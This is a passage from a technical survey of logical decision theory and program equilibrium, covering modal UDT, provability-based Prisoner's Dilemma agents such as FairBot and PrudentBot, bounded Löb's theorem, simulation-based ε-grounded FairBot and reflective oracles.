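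### How strong the axioms have to be

The theorem implies that modal UDT can get the best possible outcome on any single provably extensional problem. The rival here is the program that always takes the best action. PA proves which action this program takes, so only the outcome needs to be added as an axiom. Fallenstein's original proof similarly used an axiom that lists the true outcome of every action.

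Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff then found that each problem doesn't need its own special axiom. The outcome of a fixed action is a modal formula without letters, and PA+n proves or disproves any such formula if n is large enough, because the formula's value eventually stops changing along the chain of worlds. The proof systems PA+1, PA+2 and so on are therefore enough for all these problems. According to the comments on "Improving the modal UDT optimality result", the fact about formulas without letters is in a book by George Boolos, and the theorem also holds for a version of modal UDT that uses Nesov's rule.

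This is consistent with the evil problems, because each problem has a sufficiently large n but no single n is large enough for all problems. The table gives an example with two actions, which the agent checks in the order 1, 2. It shows what the versions of modal UDT that use PA and PA+2 do at each world in the evil problem for the PA version.

| Proof system | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 | Actual action | Payoff |
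|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PA+2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In this problem, the outcome at a world is 2 if the action differs from the one in the PA row, and 1 otherwise. At world 0 every boxed sentence is true, so the agent with PA accepts the first pair on its list, "action 1 gives 2". At world 1 this claim fails, because action 1 gave only 1 at world 0. The agent accepts "action 2 gives 2" instead, which passes because the agent didn't take action 2 at world 0. At world 2 that claim fails too, because action 2 gave 1 at world 1. The agent then accepts "action 1 gives 1" and takes action 1 from then on.

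An agent with PA+2 ignores worlds 0 and 1, which its axioms rule out. At world 3 it finds that action 1 gave 1 at world 2, so it takes action 2, which gives 2. From world 4 on, its claim about action 2 still holds. But the PA+2 version also has an evil problem, in which it gets 1 and the PA+3 version gets 2. The same is true of each later version and the one after it.

Someone who has the formulas for a problem can find a large enough n by counting boxes. If they contain m boxes, the outcomes of all the actions have settled by world m, so PA+m is enough. Modal UDT can't choose n this way, because its formulas fix its proof system before it is given a problem.

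Unlike modal UDT, an ordinary program can be optimal on every provably extensional modal problem. It can read the formulas, evaluate them on the chain of worlds for each action, and return the best action. None of these problems is an evil problem for this program, because the formulas would have to contain its answer. If they made b equal to 1, the program would return 2, and if they made b equal to 2, it would return 1. One can still write its evil problem as a universe program that runs it. The program is rational on a domain that excludes problems about itself, which fits Canning's result that different domains need different algorithms.

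No algorithm can supply a suitable true axiom for every universe program. In the world described earlier, action 0 yields a utility of 1, and action 1 yields 2 if M halts and 0 if it doesn't. If we had a true axiom that settled these utilities, we could search the proofs that use it until we found out whether M halts. An algorithm that produced such an axiom for every M would therefore solve the halting problem.

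### Problems that contain a prediction of the agent

The theorem covers problems in which the universe program runs the agent. If the universe program instead depends on what PA can prove about the agent, even very simple problems can cause trouble. Patrick LaVictoire and Herreshoff worked out the following pair of problems, in which the two actions are "left" and "right".

- In problem 1, the agent gets the good outcome exactly when PA proves that it goes left.
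- In problem 2, it gets the good outcome exactly when PA proves that it goes right.

The program "return left" succeeds in problem 1 and "return right" succeeds in problem 2, but no modal decision procedure succeeds in both. At world 0 every box is true, and a modal procedure refers to the problem only inside boxes, so it takes the same action at world 0 in both problems. Suppose this action is "left". Then in problem 2, "the agent goes right" is false at world 0, so □(the agent goes right) is false at every higher world, and the agent gets the bad outcome at those worlds whatever it does. If the action at world 0 is "right", the procedure fails in problem 1 for the same reason.

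Stronger axioms don't help, because the proof applies to modal procedures with any proof system. An ordinary program that reads which problem it faces and returns "left" or "right" accordingly succeeds in both, since PA can prove what it returns. The failure comes from considering only agents that know their universe through proofs about it and in no other way.

Fallenstein found another failure in a variant of the 5-and-10 problem. The $5 note is always worth 5. The $10 note is worth 10, unless PA proves that the agent doesn't take it, in which case it is worth 0. PA is sound, so it never proves this about an agent that takes the $10 note, and every such agent gets 10. The table shows what two versions of modal UDT do if they check the $10 note first.

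| Proof system | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA | Takes $10, gets 0 | Takes $5, gets 5 | Takes $5, gets 5 | Takes $5, gets 5 | 5 |
| PA+1 | Takes $10, gets 0 | Takes $10, gets 10 | Takes $10, gets 10 | Takes $10, gets 10 | 10 |

The agent with PA takes the $10 note only at world 0, where PA is inconsistent and proves everything, including that the agent doesn't take the note. The note is worth 0 at that world, so "If I take the $10 note, I get 0" is true at every world, and PA proves it. The agent therefore has a proof about the value of each note and takes the one that seems better.

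The agent has no sign that it has gone wrong. PA doesn't prove that the agent refuses the $10 note, so the proof about that note isn't spurious in the earlier sense, and each action has exactly one provable payoff. In the evil problem, one can defend T by saying that a different choice wouldn't have helped it. Here a different choice would have doubled the payoff, and the agent's proofs give the wrong payoff for that choice.

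The payoff in this problem depends only on the action, but PA can't prove this, because it can't prove that everything it proves is true. So the problem is fair but not provably extensional, and the theorem doesn't apply to it. The agent with PA+1 ignores world 0 and takes the $10 note. But if the condition on the $10 note refers to proofs in PA+1 instead, this agent too takes the $5 note. To get $10, it needs a stronger proof system than the one the condition refers to.

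### Obstacles in matches between modal agents

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every modal opponent also predicts an agent's behaviour, since it acts on proofs about that agent. The opponent that singles out X isn't a modal agent, because it compares texts, so it doesn't rule out that PrudentBot, or some improved version of it, is optimal among modal agents. Barasz and colleagues describe three obstacles to such optimality, each with its own program.

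*TrollBot* cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Defecting is the best move against DefectBot, because it earns 1 instead of 0. But TrollBot defects against every agent that does this, so those agents get at most 1 against TrollBot. CooperateBot gets 2 against TrollBot and 0 against DefectBot. So no agent can get the best payoff against both.

Similar opponents exist for almost any pair of modal agents. Suppose X cooperates with some modal agent W and Y defects against it. If n is large enough, an opponent that cooperates exactly when PA+n proves that the other player cooperates with W will cooperate with X and defect against Y. If X defects against W and Y cooperates, the opponent can look for a proof of defection instead. So whenever two modal agents behave differently, some third agent favours whichever one we choose. A useful standard of optimality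 has to allow an agent to lose to such opponents.

*JustBot* contains the text of a particular FairBot and cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with that FairBot, regardless of how the opponent treats JustBot itself. Modal agents respond only to behaviour, and JustBot behaves just like FairBot, so they treat the two alike and none of them can exploit JustBot. But a program that compares texts can exploit JustBot by cooperating with that FairBot and defecting against everyone else. JustBot then cooperates with the program and gets 0. A ranking based only on matches between modal agents can't show that FairBot is safer than JustBot.

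*WaitFairBot* has a version for each number K. Version K cooperates exactly when PA+K is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates with it. The consistency condition is true, but it holds on the chain only from world K+1 onwards, so the program looks just like DefectBot at worlds 0 to K.

Barasz and colleagues state that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot if K is large enough. To see why in the chain of worlds, let X be an agent that defects against DefectBot from world n onwards, and take K to be at least n. Up to world K, X sees WaitFairBot only defect, both against X and against simpler agents. X therefore acts as it would against DefectBot and defects at world K. At world K+1, WaitFairBot checks whether X cooperated at world K, finds that it didn't, and defects. The check also fails at every higher world, so WaitFairBot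 never cooperates with X.

FairBot defects against DefectBot from world 1, so it fails against WaitFairBot with K = 1, and both players get 1. A version of FairBot that looks for proofs in PA+2 reaches mutual cooperation with this WaitFairBot, and both get 2. But WaitFairBot with K = 3 defects against that version of FairBot. As with the evil problems, there is a strong enough proof system for each opponent in this family, but no single system is strong enough for all of them.

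These opponents may matter little in practice if nobody has a reason to build them. Barasz and colleagues think agents like TrollBot and JustBot are unlikely to arise naturally, and that PrudentBot may be good enough against the modal agents it is likely to meet. They ask whether this judgement can be made formal. *Problematic Problems for TDT* ends with a similar question: whether agents are more likely to face Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma than problems that simulate their own theory. Answering it would require assigning a probability to each problem, as in Dai's weighted sum. A procedure could then be best on average even though it loses on its own evil problem.

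## Working within a budget: short proofs, code comparison and simulation

FairBot and PrudentBot search through infinitely many proofs, so no computer can run them, even though a short calculation gives their moves. A program that has to act needs a method that stops. It can limit its search to short proofs, compare its opponent's source code with code it has stored, or run its opponent and copy the result. The method determines how long the program takes and which opponents it can cooperate with.

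### Bounded FairBot and the missing proof

*Bounded FairBot*, also called DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), cooperates exactly when it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent cooperates with it. It is as unexploitable as FairBot, but it misses any proof longer than k symbols. It cooperates with CooperateBot if k is large enough, but with k = 10 it defects, because a proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves, and that sentence is already longer than 10 symbols.

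When two copies of this program play each other, both cooperate once k is large enough. Each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does, so a proof of cooperation seems to need an endless chain of proofs about proofs, which could not fit in k symbols. Critch, Dennis and Russell report in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that they asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what the two programs would do. About 95% expected the searches to end without a proof and both programs to defect.

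### Löb's theorem with proof lengths

The result follows from a theorem that Critch proved in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Write □[n] φ for "φ has a proof of at most n symbols". The proof system has to meet two main conditions:

- It can write a number k with about log k symbols. The traditional notation of PA writes 5 as SSSSS0, so a sentence that mentions k would have more than k symbols, and no proof of it would fit the budget.
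- It can check its own proofs at a limited cost. If φ has a proof of n symbols, then □[n] φ has a proof of at most E(n) symbols, where E is some computable function, and the system can prove this fact about itself.

**Bounded Löb's theorem.** Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows faster than E(c·log k) for every constant c. If the system proves "for every k, □[f(k)] p(k) → p(k)", then for some number K, it also proves "for every k above K, p(k)".

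For the two copies, let p(k) be the statement "bounded FairBot with budget k cooperates with its copy", and let f(k) be k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, both copies find it and cooperate, so p(k) is true. The system can carry out this argument itself, as the theorem requires, so the copies cooperate for every k above K.

The proof of the theorem follows the earlier proof of Löb's theorem but also tracks lengths. To keep the numbers simple, suppose E(n) is at most a fixed multiple of n. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence ψ(k) equivalent to "□[√k] ψ(k) → p(k)".

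1. One proof of fixed length shows, for every k, that ψ(k) implies "□[√k] ψ(k) → p(k)". Applying it to a particular k adds only about log k symbols, to write k down.
2. Suppose that ψ(k) has a proof of at most √k symbols. Joining it to line 1 gives a proof of "□[√k] ψ(k) → p(k)" that is only slightly longer than √k.
3. Checking the supposed proof of ψ(k) inside the system gives a proof of □[√k] ψ(k) with at most E(√k) symbols.
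4. Lines 2 and 3 together give a proof of p(k) with little more than √k + E(√k) symbols. This is less than k if k is large enough.
5. Both copies find this proof and cooperate, so p(k) is true.
6. Lines 2 to 5 show that □[√k] ψ(k) → p(k), which is equivalent to ψ(k). This argument has a fixed length and covers every large k at once.
7. For a particular k, the argument becomes a proof of ψ(k) with about log k additional symbols. If k is large enough, the total is below √k, so □[√k] ψ(k) is true.
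8. Lines 6 and 7 give p(k).

Suppose that k is 10¹² and that checking a proof takes 100 times as many symbols as the proof itself. Then √k is a million, and the proof in line 4 has about 101 million symbols if the fixed parts are short. This fits the budget easily. Nobody has to write out the chain of proofs about proofs, because ψ(k) refers to itself. The proof barely grows as k increases, while the budget grows in proportion to k.

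Critch uses the match to criticise causal decision theory. Suppose that the two copies run on computers in separate rooms and print their moves at the same moment. Printing D instead of C in one room has no effect on the other room, so under causal decision theory it appears to gain 1. But the outcome that would bring this gain is logically impossible, because no program can ever print D while bounded FairBot prints C against it. Two of the payoffs in the Newcomb program were also logically impossible.

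### Programs with different texts and budgets

Critch also proved a version for programs written by different people. Each program must cooperate whenever there is a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) symbols that its opponent will cooperate, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's text and G is a function that grows fast enough. The program therefore needs a slightly larger budget against an opponent with a longer text. Any two designs of this kind cooperate if both budgets are above a certain threshold, even if the budgets differ.

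The allowance G(ℓ) is needed because a proof about an opponent has to mention the opponent. If the opponent's text contains a budget with two million digits, a program limited to a million symbols may be unable to write down the sentence it has to prove. If checking proofs takes a fixed multiple of their length, an allowance of 7ℓ² is enough. For an opponent whose text is 1,000 symbols long, that is 7 million additional symbols.

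There must also be a short proof that the opponent will cooperate. If the opponent's code is too complicated for such a proof, bounded FairBot defects, even against a program that would have cooperated. Critch, Dennis and Russell see an advantage in this, because it gives programmers a reason to write code that others can analyse.

### How large the budget has to be

The theorem shows that K exists but doesn't give its value. Levine lists finding that value as an open problem and suggests starting with two specific programs in a weak proof system and tabulating the smallest budget at which they cooperate.

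In their 2026 preprint, Duclaux and colleagues specified one proof system in full. Critch, Dennis and Russell had assumed that E(n) is a fixed multiple of n. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, for their system, a polynomial of degree 16 is enough. The theorem still holds with this bound, because it uses E only for proofs that are short compared with k. But even if we ignore all other constants, (log₂ k)¹⁶ stays below k only once k is above about 3 × 10³², so a threshold calculated from this bound would be useless in practice. The true threshold could be far lower, because the polynomial is only an upper bound. Proving the bound took 96,000 of the roughly 159,000 lines in their Lean code. Language-model agents wrote most of that code, and Lean checked every step.

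The running time is a separate problem, because trying all texts in alphabetical order takes time exponential in k. Critch, Dennis and Russell reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both programs try the proof of their own cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. Critch and his colleagues conjecture that two bounded FairBots with well-chosen search strategies could cooperate on an ordinary computer, but leave building such a pair as an open problem.

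Searching for proofs in a good order saves time only when there is a proof to find. Bounded FairBot has to check every text of up to k symbols before it defects against DefectBot. It could stop early if it also looked for proofs that its opponent defects, but for some opponents there is no short proof of either cooperation or defection.

### Programs that cooperate by default

CUPOD, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", is the mirror image of bounded FairBot. Critch, Dennis and Russell study it along with three other programs, and all four search for a proof of at most k symbols.

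| Program | Sentence it tries to prove | If it finds a proof | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded FairBot | The opponent cooperates | C | D |
| CUPOD | The opponent defects | D | C |
| CIMCIC | If this program cooperates, so does the opponent | C | D |
| DIMCID | If this program cooperates, the opponent defects | D | C |

CUPOD looks like the friendlier program because it defects only after proving that its opponent defects, so it never exploits anyone. But it can be exploited. When the limit on proof length is k = 10, it finds no proof that DefectBot defects, so it cooperates and gets 0. With k = 10⁹, which allows a proof of about 200,000 pages, it finds a proof and defects.

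Yet by the bounded theorem, two CUPODs defect against each other when k is large, just as two reversed FairBots with unlimited searches do. Each CUPOD gets 1, while two copies of the more suspicious program get 2 each.

CIMCIC has a weaker condition for cooperating than bounded FairBot, since it only needs a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent does too. Adding a few symbols to a proof that both cooperate turns it into a proof of this implication, which is enough for the bounded theorem to apply. So two CIMCICs cooperate for large k, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. CIMCIC and bounded FairBot also cooperate with each other for large k.

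The effect also occurs when agents cooperate only with some probability. One version of bounded FairBot cooperates with probability q if it proves that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. For large k, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1. For q = 0.9, this lower bound is 0.8, or 0.81 if their random numbers are independent.

Critch, Dennis and Russell suggest that organisations could use the same kind of circular argument. Two companies each adopt a policy of cooperating once they know that the other will. They inspect each other's rules and staff, then sign a statement that both are going to cooperate. Each company can read the statement, conclude that the other will cooperate, and so make it true, without a contract or any enforcement. Companies with a policy like CUPOD's might start to defect once they open their books, so Critch, Dennis and Russell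 advise changing such a policy first. This is an analogy, not a theorem about companies. To make the analogy closer, they ask whether one can prove Löb's theorem with a proof that refers directly to itself, without the sentence ψ.

### Exchanging cooperation and defection

Critch, Dennis and Russell could not prove what happens when bounded FairBot meets CUPOD with the same budget k. They conjectured that, for large k, bounded FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates. Each program is the other with C and D exchanged, but this symmetry doesn't settle the outcome, because the proof checker they both use isn't symmetric. If a system defines C as 0 and D as 1, a proof about cooperation may be a few symbols shorter than the matching proof about defection, so it could fit the budget when the other doesn't.

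Duclaux and colleagues remove this obstacle by building the symmetry into the proof system. They add two constants to PA, one for each action, and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without fixing which is which. They also add the same axiom with the constants swapped, so swapping the constants throughout any proof gives another valid proof of the same length.

The outcome then takes only a few steps.

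1. Bounded FairBot looks for a proof that CUPOD cooperates with it.
2. CUPOD looks for a proof that bounded FairBot defects against it.
3. Exchanging C and D turns the first sentence into the second, so both have a proof of at most k symbols or neither does.
4. If both had one, bounded FairBot would cooperate and CUPOD would defect. Bounded FairBot would then have proved something false, which is impossible because the system is sound.
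5. So neither search succeeds. Bounded FairBot defects and gets 3, while CUPOD cooperates and gets 0.

Step 3 is harder than it looks because a sentence about a program contains the program's code number, and exchanging the two constants doesn't change the digits of that number. Duclaux and colleagues solve this by naming each program with an expression that contains the constants. Exchanging the constants then turns a program's name into the name of its mirror image.

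The result holds for every k because the argument does not depend on how long any proof is. CUPOD cooperates with bounded FairBot, but no proof of this is short enough for bounded FairBot to find. The result applies only to the symmetric system, so the original conjecture remains open for systems that treat the two actions differently.

### A condition that fulfils itself

Duclaux and colleagues also found that DIMCID defects against every program when k is large. This corrects a mistake in the 2022 paper by Critch, Dennis and Russell, which set the match between DIMCID and CooperateBot as an easy exercise with mutual cooperation as the answer.

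DIMCID defects whatever its opponent does, for the same reason that spurious proofs arise in the 5-and-10 problem. It defects if it proves "if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects". Suppose there is a short proof that DIMCID defects. That proof shows that the first part of the implication is false, so the implication also has a short proof. DIMCID finds this second proof and defects. Since a short proof of its defection would make it defect, the bounded theorem implies that it does.

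CIMCIC avoids the same failure, although its condition is also an implication. If CIMCIC found a proof that it defects, its implication would be true and it would cooperate, contradicting the proof. Since the system is sound, CIMCIC never finds such a proof. Nesov's rule protects an agent from spurious proofs in much the same way.

### Proving that a search has failed

In most of the matches that are still unsettled, the question is whether a program can prove, within its own budget, that another program's search has found nothing. For any particular search, the system can prove this by checking every text, but the proof may be too long.

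In some cases, any proof of a true statement about a program must be longer than the program's search limit. Consider a program that looks for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it defects against a copy of itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate, and the proof would be wrong. So it finds none and therefore defects. The statement that it defects is true, but any proof of it must be longer than k symbols.

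For other searches, nobody knows whether there is a short proof that the search failed. A proof that a search of length k has failed also shows that no contradiction has a proof of about k symbols, because everything follows from a contradiction. So Duclaux and colleagues ask how many symbols the system needs to prove that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that it needs at least n^c symbols, for some positive constant c. Whether about n symbols are enough is, as far as Duclaux and colleagues know, an open problem. The outcome depends on questions of this kind in 9 of the 78 possible matches among the twelve programs in their main table.

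| Question from 2022 | Answer for the 2026 proof system |
|---|---|
| Bounded FairBot against CUPOD | D, C for every k |
| Bounded FairBot against DIMCID | D, D for large k |
| CUPOD against CIMCIC | C, C or C, D or D, D, depending on whether two proofs fit the budget |
| Is there a bounded PrudentBot? | Yes, but its match with its own copy is unsettled |

When bounded PrudentBot plays bounded FairBot, its DefectBot test requires a proof that a search has failed. The original PrudentBot could use PA+1 for this, but as Duclaux and colleagues put it, a program with a budget has no stronger system to move to, only a larger budget. If the proof doesn't fit in the budget, bounded PrudentBot defects against bounded FairBot and against its own copy, and every owner gets 1. If it fits, they all cooperate.

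In 2022, Critch, Dennis and Russell also asked for a version of the logic GL that tracks proof lengths, and for an extension to the Haskell program for modal agents that would report the budget each match needs. Without these, the quick calculation on the chain of worlds doesn't show whether real programs with a given budget would behave the same way.

### Comparing texts

CliqueBot avoids these questions. It compares two texts symbol by symbol, so it always stops, in time proportional to their length. But the two owners have to agree on the exact text beforehand.

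An owner can make the test more tolerant, for example by giving it a list of acceptable texts, or by deleting comments and renaming variables in a standard way before the comparison. This allows for the most common differences. But by Rice's theorem, no test can recognise every program that behaves like CliqueBot.

Text comparison can also enforce many different agreements. For example, the owners might agree that one program always cooperates and the other cooperates with probability 3/4. The first owner then gets 1.5 on average and the second 2.25. Each program defects if the other's text isn't what was agreed, so an owner who departs from the agreement gets at most 1. Tennenholtz proved a general result of this kind, known in game theory as a *folk theorem*. Roughly, programs can sustain any achievable outcome in which each player gets at least as much as the others could hold them down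 to. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) points out that the more robust designs proposed up to then don't achieve all of these outcomes in games with many players.

### Looking for consistent moves

Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge wanted programs to respond to other programs' behaviour instead of their text, without searching for proofs. Each program is a set of rules whose conditions can mention what the other programs do. They propose a move for every player, then use *model checking*, which automatically tests whether a given situation satisfies a formula, to check whether each move agrees with that player's rules.

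With two players and two moves each, there are only four combinations to check, so the test is very fast. With 30 players, there are 2³⁰, or about a billion, to check unless a cleverer method rules out many at once. If no player's move depends on itself, directly or through other players' moves, one can work out the moves in order, and exactly one combination is consistent. For example, CooperateBot always cooperates, so a program that copies its opponent must cooperate with it.

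Barasz and colleagues rejected this approach because circles can allow several consistent combinations or none. An added rule could pick the consistent outcome that is best for both players, but in many games the players disagree about which is best, and the rule doesn't help when no consistent outcome exists.

Bounded proof search always gives exactly one outcome, because a program makes a default move if its search fails. However, the outcome can depend on the default. Bounded FairBot and CUPOD both turn "do what the opponent does" into a program that halts, but two copies of bounded FairBot reach the opposite outcome from two copies of CUPOD.

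### Running the opponent

In 2019 Oesterheld proposed *ε-grounded FairBot*, a program that runs its opponent without the risk that two copies run each other forever. The ε stands for a small probability.

```
def grounded_fairbot(opponent):
    if random() < epsilon:
        return "C"
    return run(opponent, grounded_fairbot)
```

With probability ε it cooperates straight away. Otherwise it runs its opponent against itself and copies the result.

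When two copies meet, the first may run the second, which may run the first again, and so on. Each call has probability ε of ending the chain, so the probability of exactly n calls is (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹·ε, and the average number of calls is 1/ε. The last call returns C and every earlier call copies it, so both programs always cooperate. With ε = 0.1, the average is 10 calls, and the chain exceeds 50 calls about once in 200 matches. The chain has no fixed maximum length, but it ends with probability 1.

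To see when this is an equilibrium, suppose that the other owner submits a program that cooperates with probability p against ε-grounded FairBot. ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability

r = ε + (1 − ε)·p.

The other owner gets 2r on average by cooperating and 3r + (1 − r) = 1 + 2r by defecting. Weighting these by p and 1 − p gives

2r + 1 − p = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)·p.

If ε is below 1/2, the expected payoff rises with p, so the best choice is always to cooperate and get 2. A program that always defects gets 1 + 2ε, which is more than 2 only when ε is above 1/2, so cooperation is stable for any ε up to 1/2. Oesterheld's paper gives a limit of 2/3 because it uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, for which the condition is 1 + 3ε ≤ 3.

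A smaller ε makes the program harder to exploit but lengthens the chain.

| ε | Average calls between two copies | Its average payoff against DefectBot | DefectBot's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 1.02 |

Unlike bounded FairBot, ε-grounded FairBot isn't completely safe, though its owner can make the loss as small as they like. It also relies on its opponent behaving the same in a simulation as in the real match. An opponent that could tell the difference, perhaps by measuring how much memory it has, could cooperate in simulations and defect in the match. If ε-grounded FairBot meets an opponent that never halts, it usually never halts either. If it meets a bounded FairBot that searches in alphabetical order, it has to wait for the whole search.

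In return, an agent that simulates its opponent doesn't need to understand it. The agent can handle tangled code that defeats a search for short proofs, as long as the code runs quickly. Oesterheld has argued that simulation takes less computation than proof search, and Levine reports that its supporters also find it more robust and "less mind-bending". Choosing a good order for the proof search narrows the gap only for programs whose designers know which proofs to try first.

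### More than two players

With three players, a program that simulates must run both of the others, and each of those may run two more. Each call then starts 2(1 − ε) further calls on average. For ε = 0.1 this is 1.8, so ten levels down there are about 357 calls on average, and the process may never end. It is certain to end only if ε is at least 1/2.

A shared source of random numbers avoids this. If all calls at the same depth read the same random number, they all stop together, so the recursion eventually ends. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer studied a more general family of simulating programs and characterised the equilibria they achieve. They proved a folk theorem for such programs when the programs share random numbers. Without shared randomness, simulation sustains more outcomes than ε-grounded FairBot alone, but not all the outcomes that Tennenholtz's text comparison sustains.

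### Whether the designs cooperate with one another

Two owners may each choose a sensible method without consulting the other. Whether their programs then cooperate depends on what each program requires of its opponent.

| Program | What its opponent must do to get cooperation | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Have exactly the same text | Time proportional to the length of the text |
| Bounded FairBot | Cooperate, with a proof of at most k symbols | Up to exponential time in k |
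| ε-grounded FairBot | Cooperate whenever it runs | The opponent's running time, and about 1/ε calls against a copy |

Oesterheld compared these approaches in versions with unlimited proof search. CliqueBot does not achieve mutual cooperation with any of the other designs, because none of them has the same text. FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and ε-grounded FairBot all cooperate with one another if PrudentBot's test is slightly relaxed. Each of these pairs is also a program equilibrium if ε is small enough.

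The proof that FairBot and ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other again uses Löb's theorem. If there is a proof that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, FairBot cooperates. If FairBot cooperates, so does ε-grounded FairBot, because it either cooperates straight away or copies FairBot. So if there is a proof that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, it does cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists, and both programs cooperate.

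CIMCIC looks for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent does too. Against ε-grounded FairBot, this follows directly from the opponent's code, without Löb's theorem. PA normally deals with deterministic programs, so we can treat the random numbers as a string of bits that the program receives as input. If ε is 1/8, for example, the program cooperates immediately when the first three bits are zero, and a proof only has to consider two cases: either those bits are all zero or they aren't.

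PrudentBot's test has to be relaxed because ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε and so fails the original test. Oesterheld's version requires only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ, so ε-grounded FairBot passes if θ is at most 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1, PrudentBot cooperates if θ is 0.9 but defects if θ is 0.95.

Oesterheld mostly sets aside the difference between limited and unlimited proof search, but notes that it matters more for PrudentBot, and the 2026 results support this. A bounded PrudentBot can prove quite easily that ε-grounded FairBot usually defects against DefectBot, because that takes a single run and no failed search. Against a copy of itself, it has to prove that a search as long as its own budget finds nothing, and nobody knows whether it can.

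## Using probabilities and approximations instead of proofs

A program that acts only on proofs has nothing to act on when its search fails, but an agent that uses probabilities can still choose. If it gives an action a 90% chance of yielding 10 and a 10% chance of yielding 0, it values the action at 9 and prefers it to a certain 5, even if PA proves nothing about either payoff. However, an agent that relies on a probability of 90% will sometimes be wrong, so it lacks FairBot's guarantee of never being exploited, which holds because everything PA proves is true. The agent also needs a source of probabilities that still works when other programs use the same source to predict the agent.

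### Two programs that try to outguess each other

In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins 1 if the choices match, and the second wins 1 if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs, and each can work out what the other will do. If the first plays heads, the second plays tails, but then the first would do better with tails, and so on. The players can't both predict correctly and choose their best reply. A halting oracle doesn't help, because it answers questions only about ordinary programs, and both players here use an oracle.

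Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, use an oracle that sometimes answers at random. The programs can toss coins and call the oracle. A question to the oracle consists of a program M and a number p between 0 and 1, and the answer depends on the probability that M returns 1:

- If this probability is above p, the oracle answers 1.
- If it is below p, the oracle answers 0.
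- If it is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, with any probabilities.

An oracle is *reflective* if it follows these rules for every program M that is certain to halt and return 0 or 1, even if M calls the same oracle.

A program can query the oracle about whether the program itself returns 1 with probability above 1/2, and then return the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered 1, the program would always return 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering 0 would be wrong too. But if the oracle gives each answer half the time, the program returns 1 exactly half the time, so the third rule applies and allows both answers.

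The same thing happens in Matching Pennies. Let 1 stand for heads, and let p and q be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads. The first player expects to win q by playing heads and 1 − q by playing tails, so heads is better by 2q − 1. It writes an auxiliary program E₁ that returns 1 with probability

(1 + the advantage of heads)/2 = (1 + 2q − 1)/2 = q.

It then queries the oracle on whether E₁ returns 1 with probability above 1/2 and plays the answer, which is heads if q is above 1/2 and tails if q is below 1/2. The second player does the same with its own payoffs, using an auxiliary program E₂ that returns 1 with probability 1 − p.

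If q were above 1/2, p would be 1, so E₂ would never return 1 and q would be 0. If q were below 1/2, p would be 0 and q would be 1. So q must be 1/2. The second player randomises only if E₂ returns 1 exactly half the time, so p is 1/2 as well. Each player tosses a fair coin, and neither could do better.

This avoids the endless regress of two programs that simulate each other. E₁ runs the second player's program, but that program only queries the oracle once and stops.

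A reflective oracle also helps against the driver M, who runs the other driver's program R and makes the opposite choice. If R uses the oracle to compare left with right, the only consistent result is that R chooses each side half the time. M's run of R and R's own choice use independent calls to the oracle, so the drivers pass safely half the time. M is equally likely to be on either side, so R can't do better and is a best reply to M. This was impossible when R had to be an ordinary program.

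Fallenstein and colleagues prove that programs of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium, some reflective oracle makes the programs play it. Which equilibrium the players reach therefore depends on the oracle. For example, two drivers who want to pass each other safely are in equilibrium if both keep left, if both keep right, or if both choose a side by tossing a coin, in which case they crash half the time.

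The programs also compare actions as causal decision theory does, so two copies of the same program defect against each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, whereas two copies of FairBot cooperate.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

The existence proof uses two infinite tables. One gives, for every question, the probability that the oracle answers 1, and the other gives, for every program, the probability that it returns 1. Any pair of tables can be revised as follows.

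1. In the oracle table, look up the program's probability in the other table. If it is above p, write 1. If it is below p, write 0. If it equals p, write any number from 0 to 1.
2. In the program table, work out what one step of the program implies. If the program halts, write its output. If it tosses a coin, write the average of the entries for the two ways it could continue, weighted by their probabilities. If it calls the oracle, do the same with the probability from the oracle table.

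A pair of tables describes a reflective oracle if this revision can leave the pair unchanged. Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that such a pair exists. The theorem requires the permitted revisions to have no gaps, and they have none because any number may be written in a tie.

The program that contradicts the oracle shows why the rule for ties is needed. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1 about this program, so that the program returns 1 with probability 1 − x. The revised value of x is 1 if x is below 1/2 and 0 if x is above 1/2. Without the rule for ties, the revised value jumps from 1 to 0 and never equals x. The rule permits any revised value from 0 to 1 when x = 1/2, so the revised value can equal x there.

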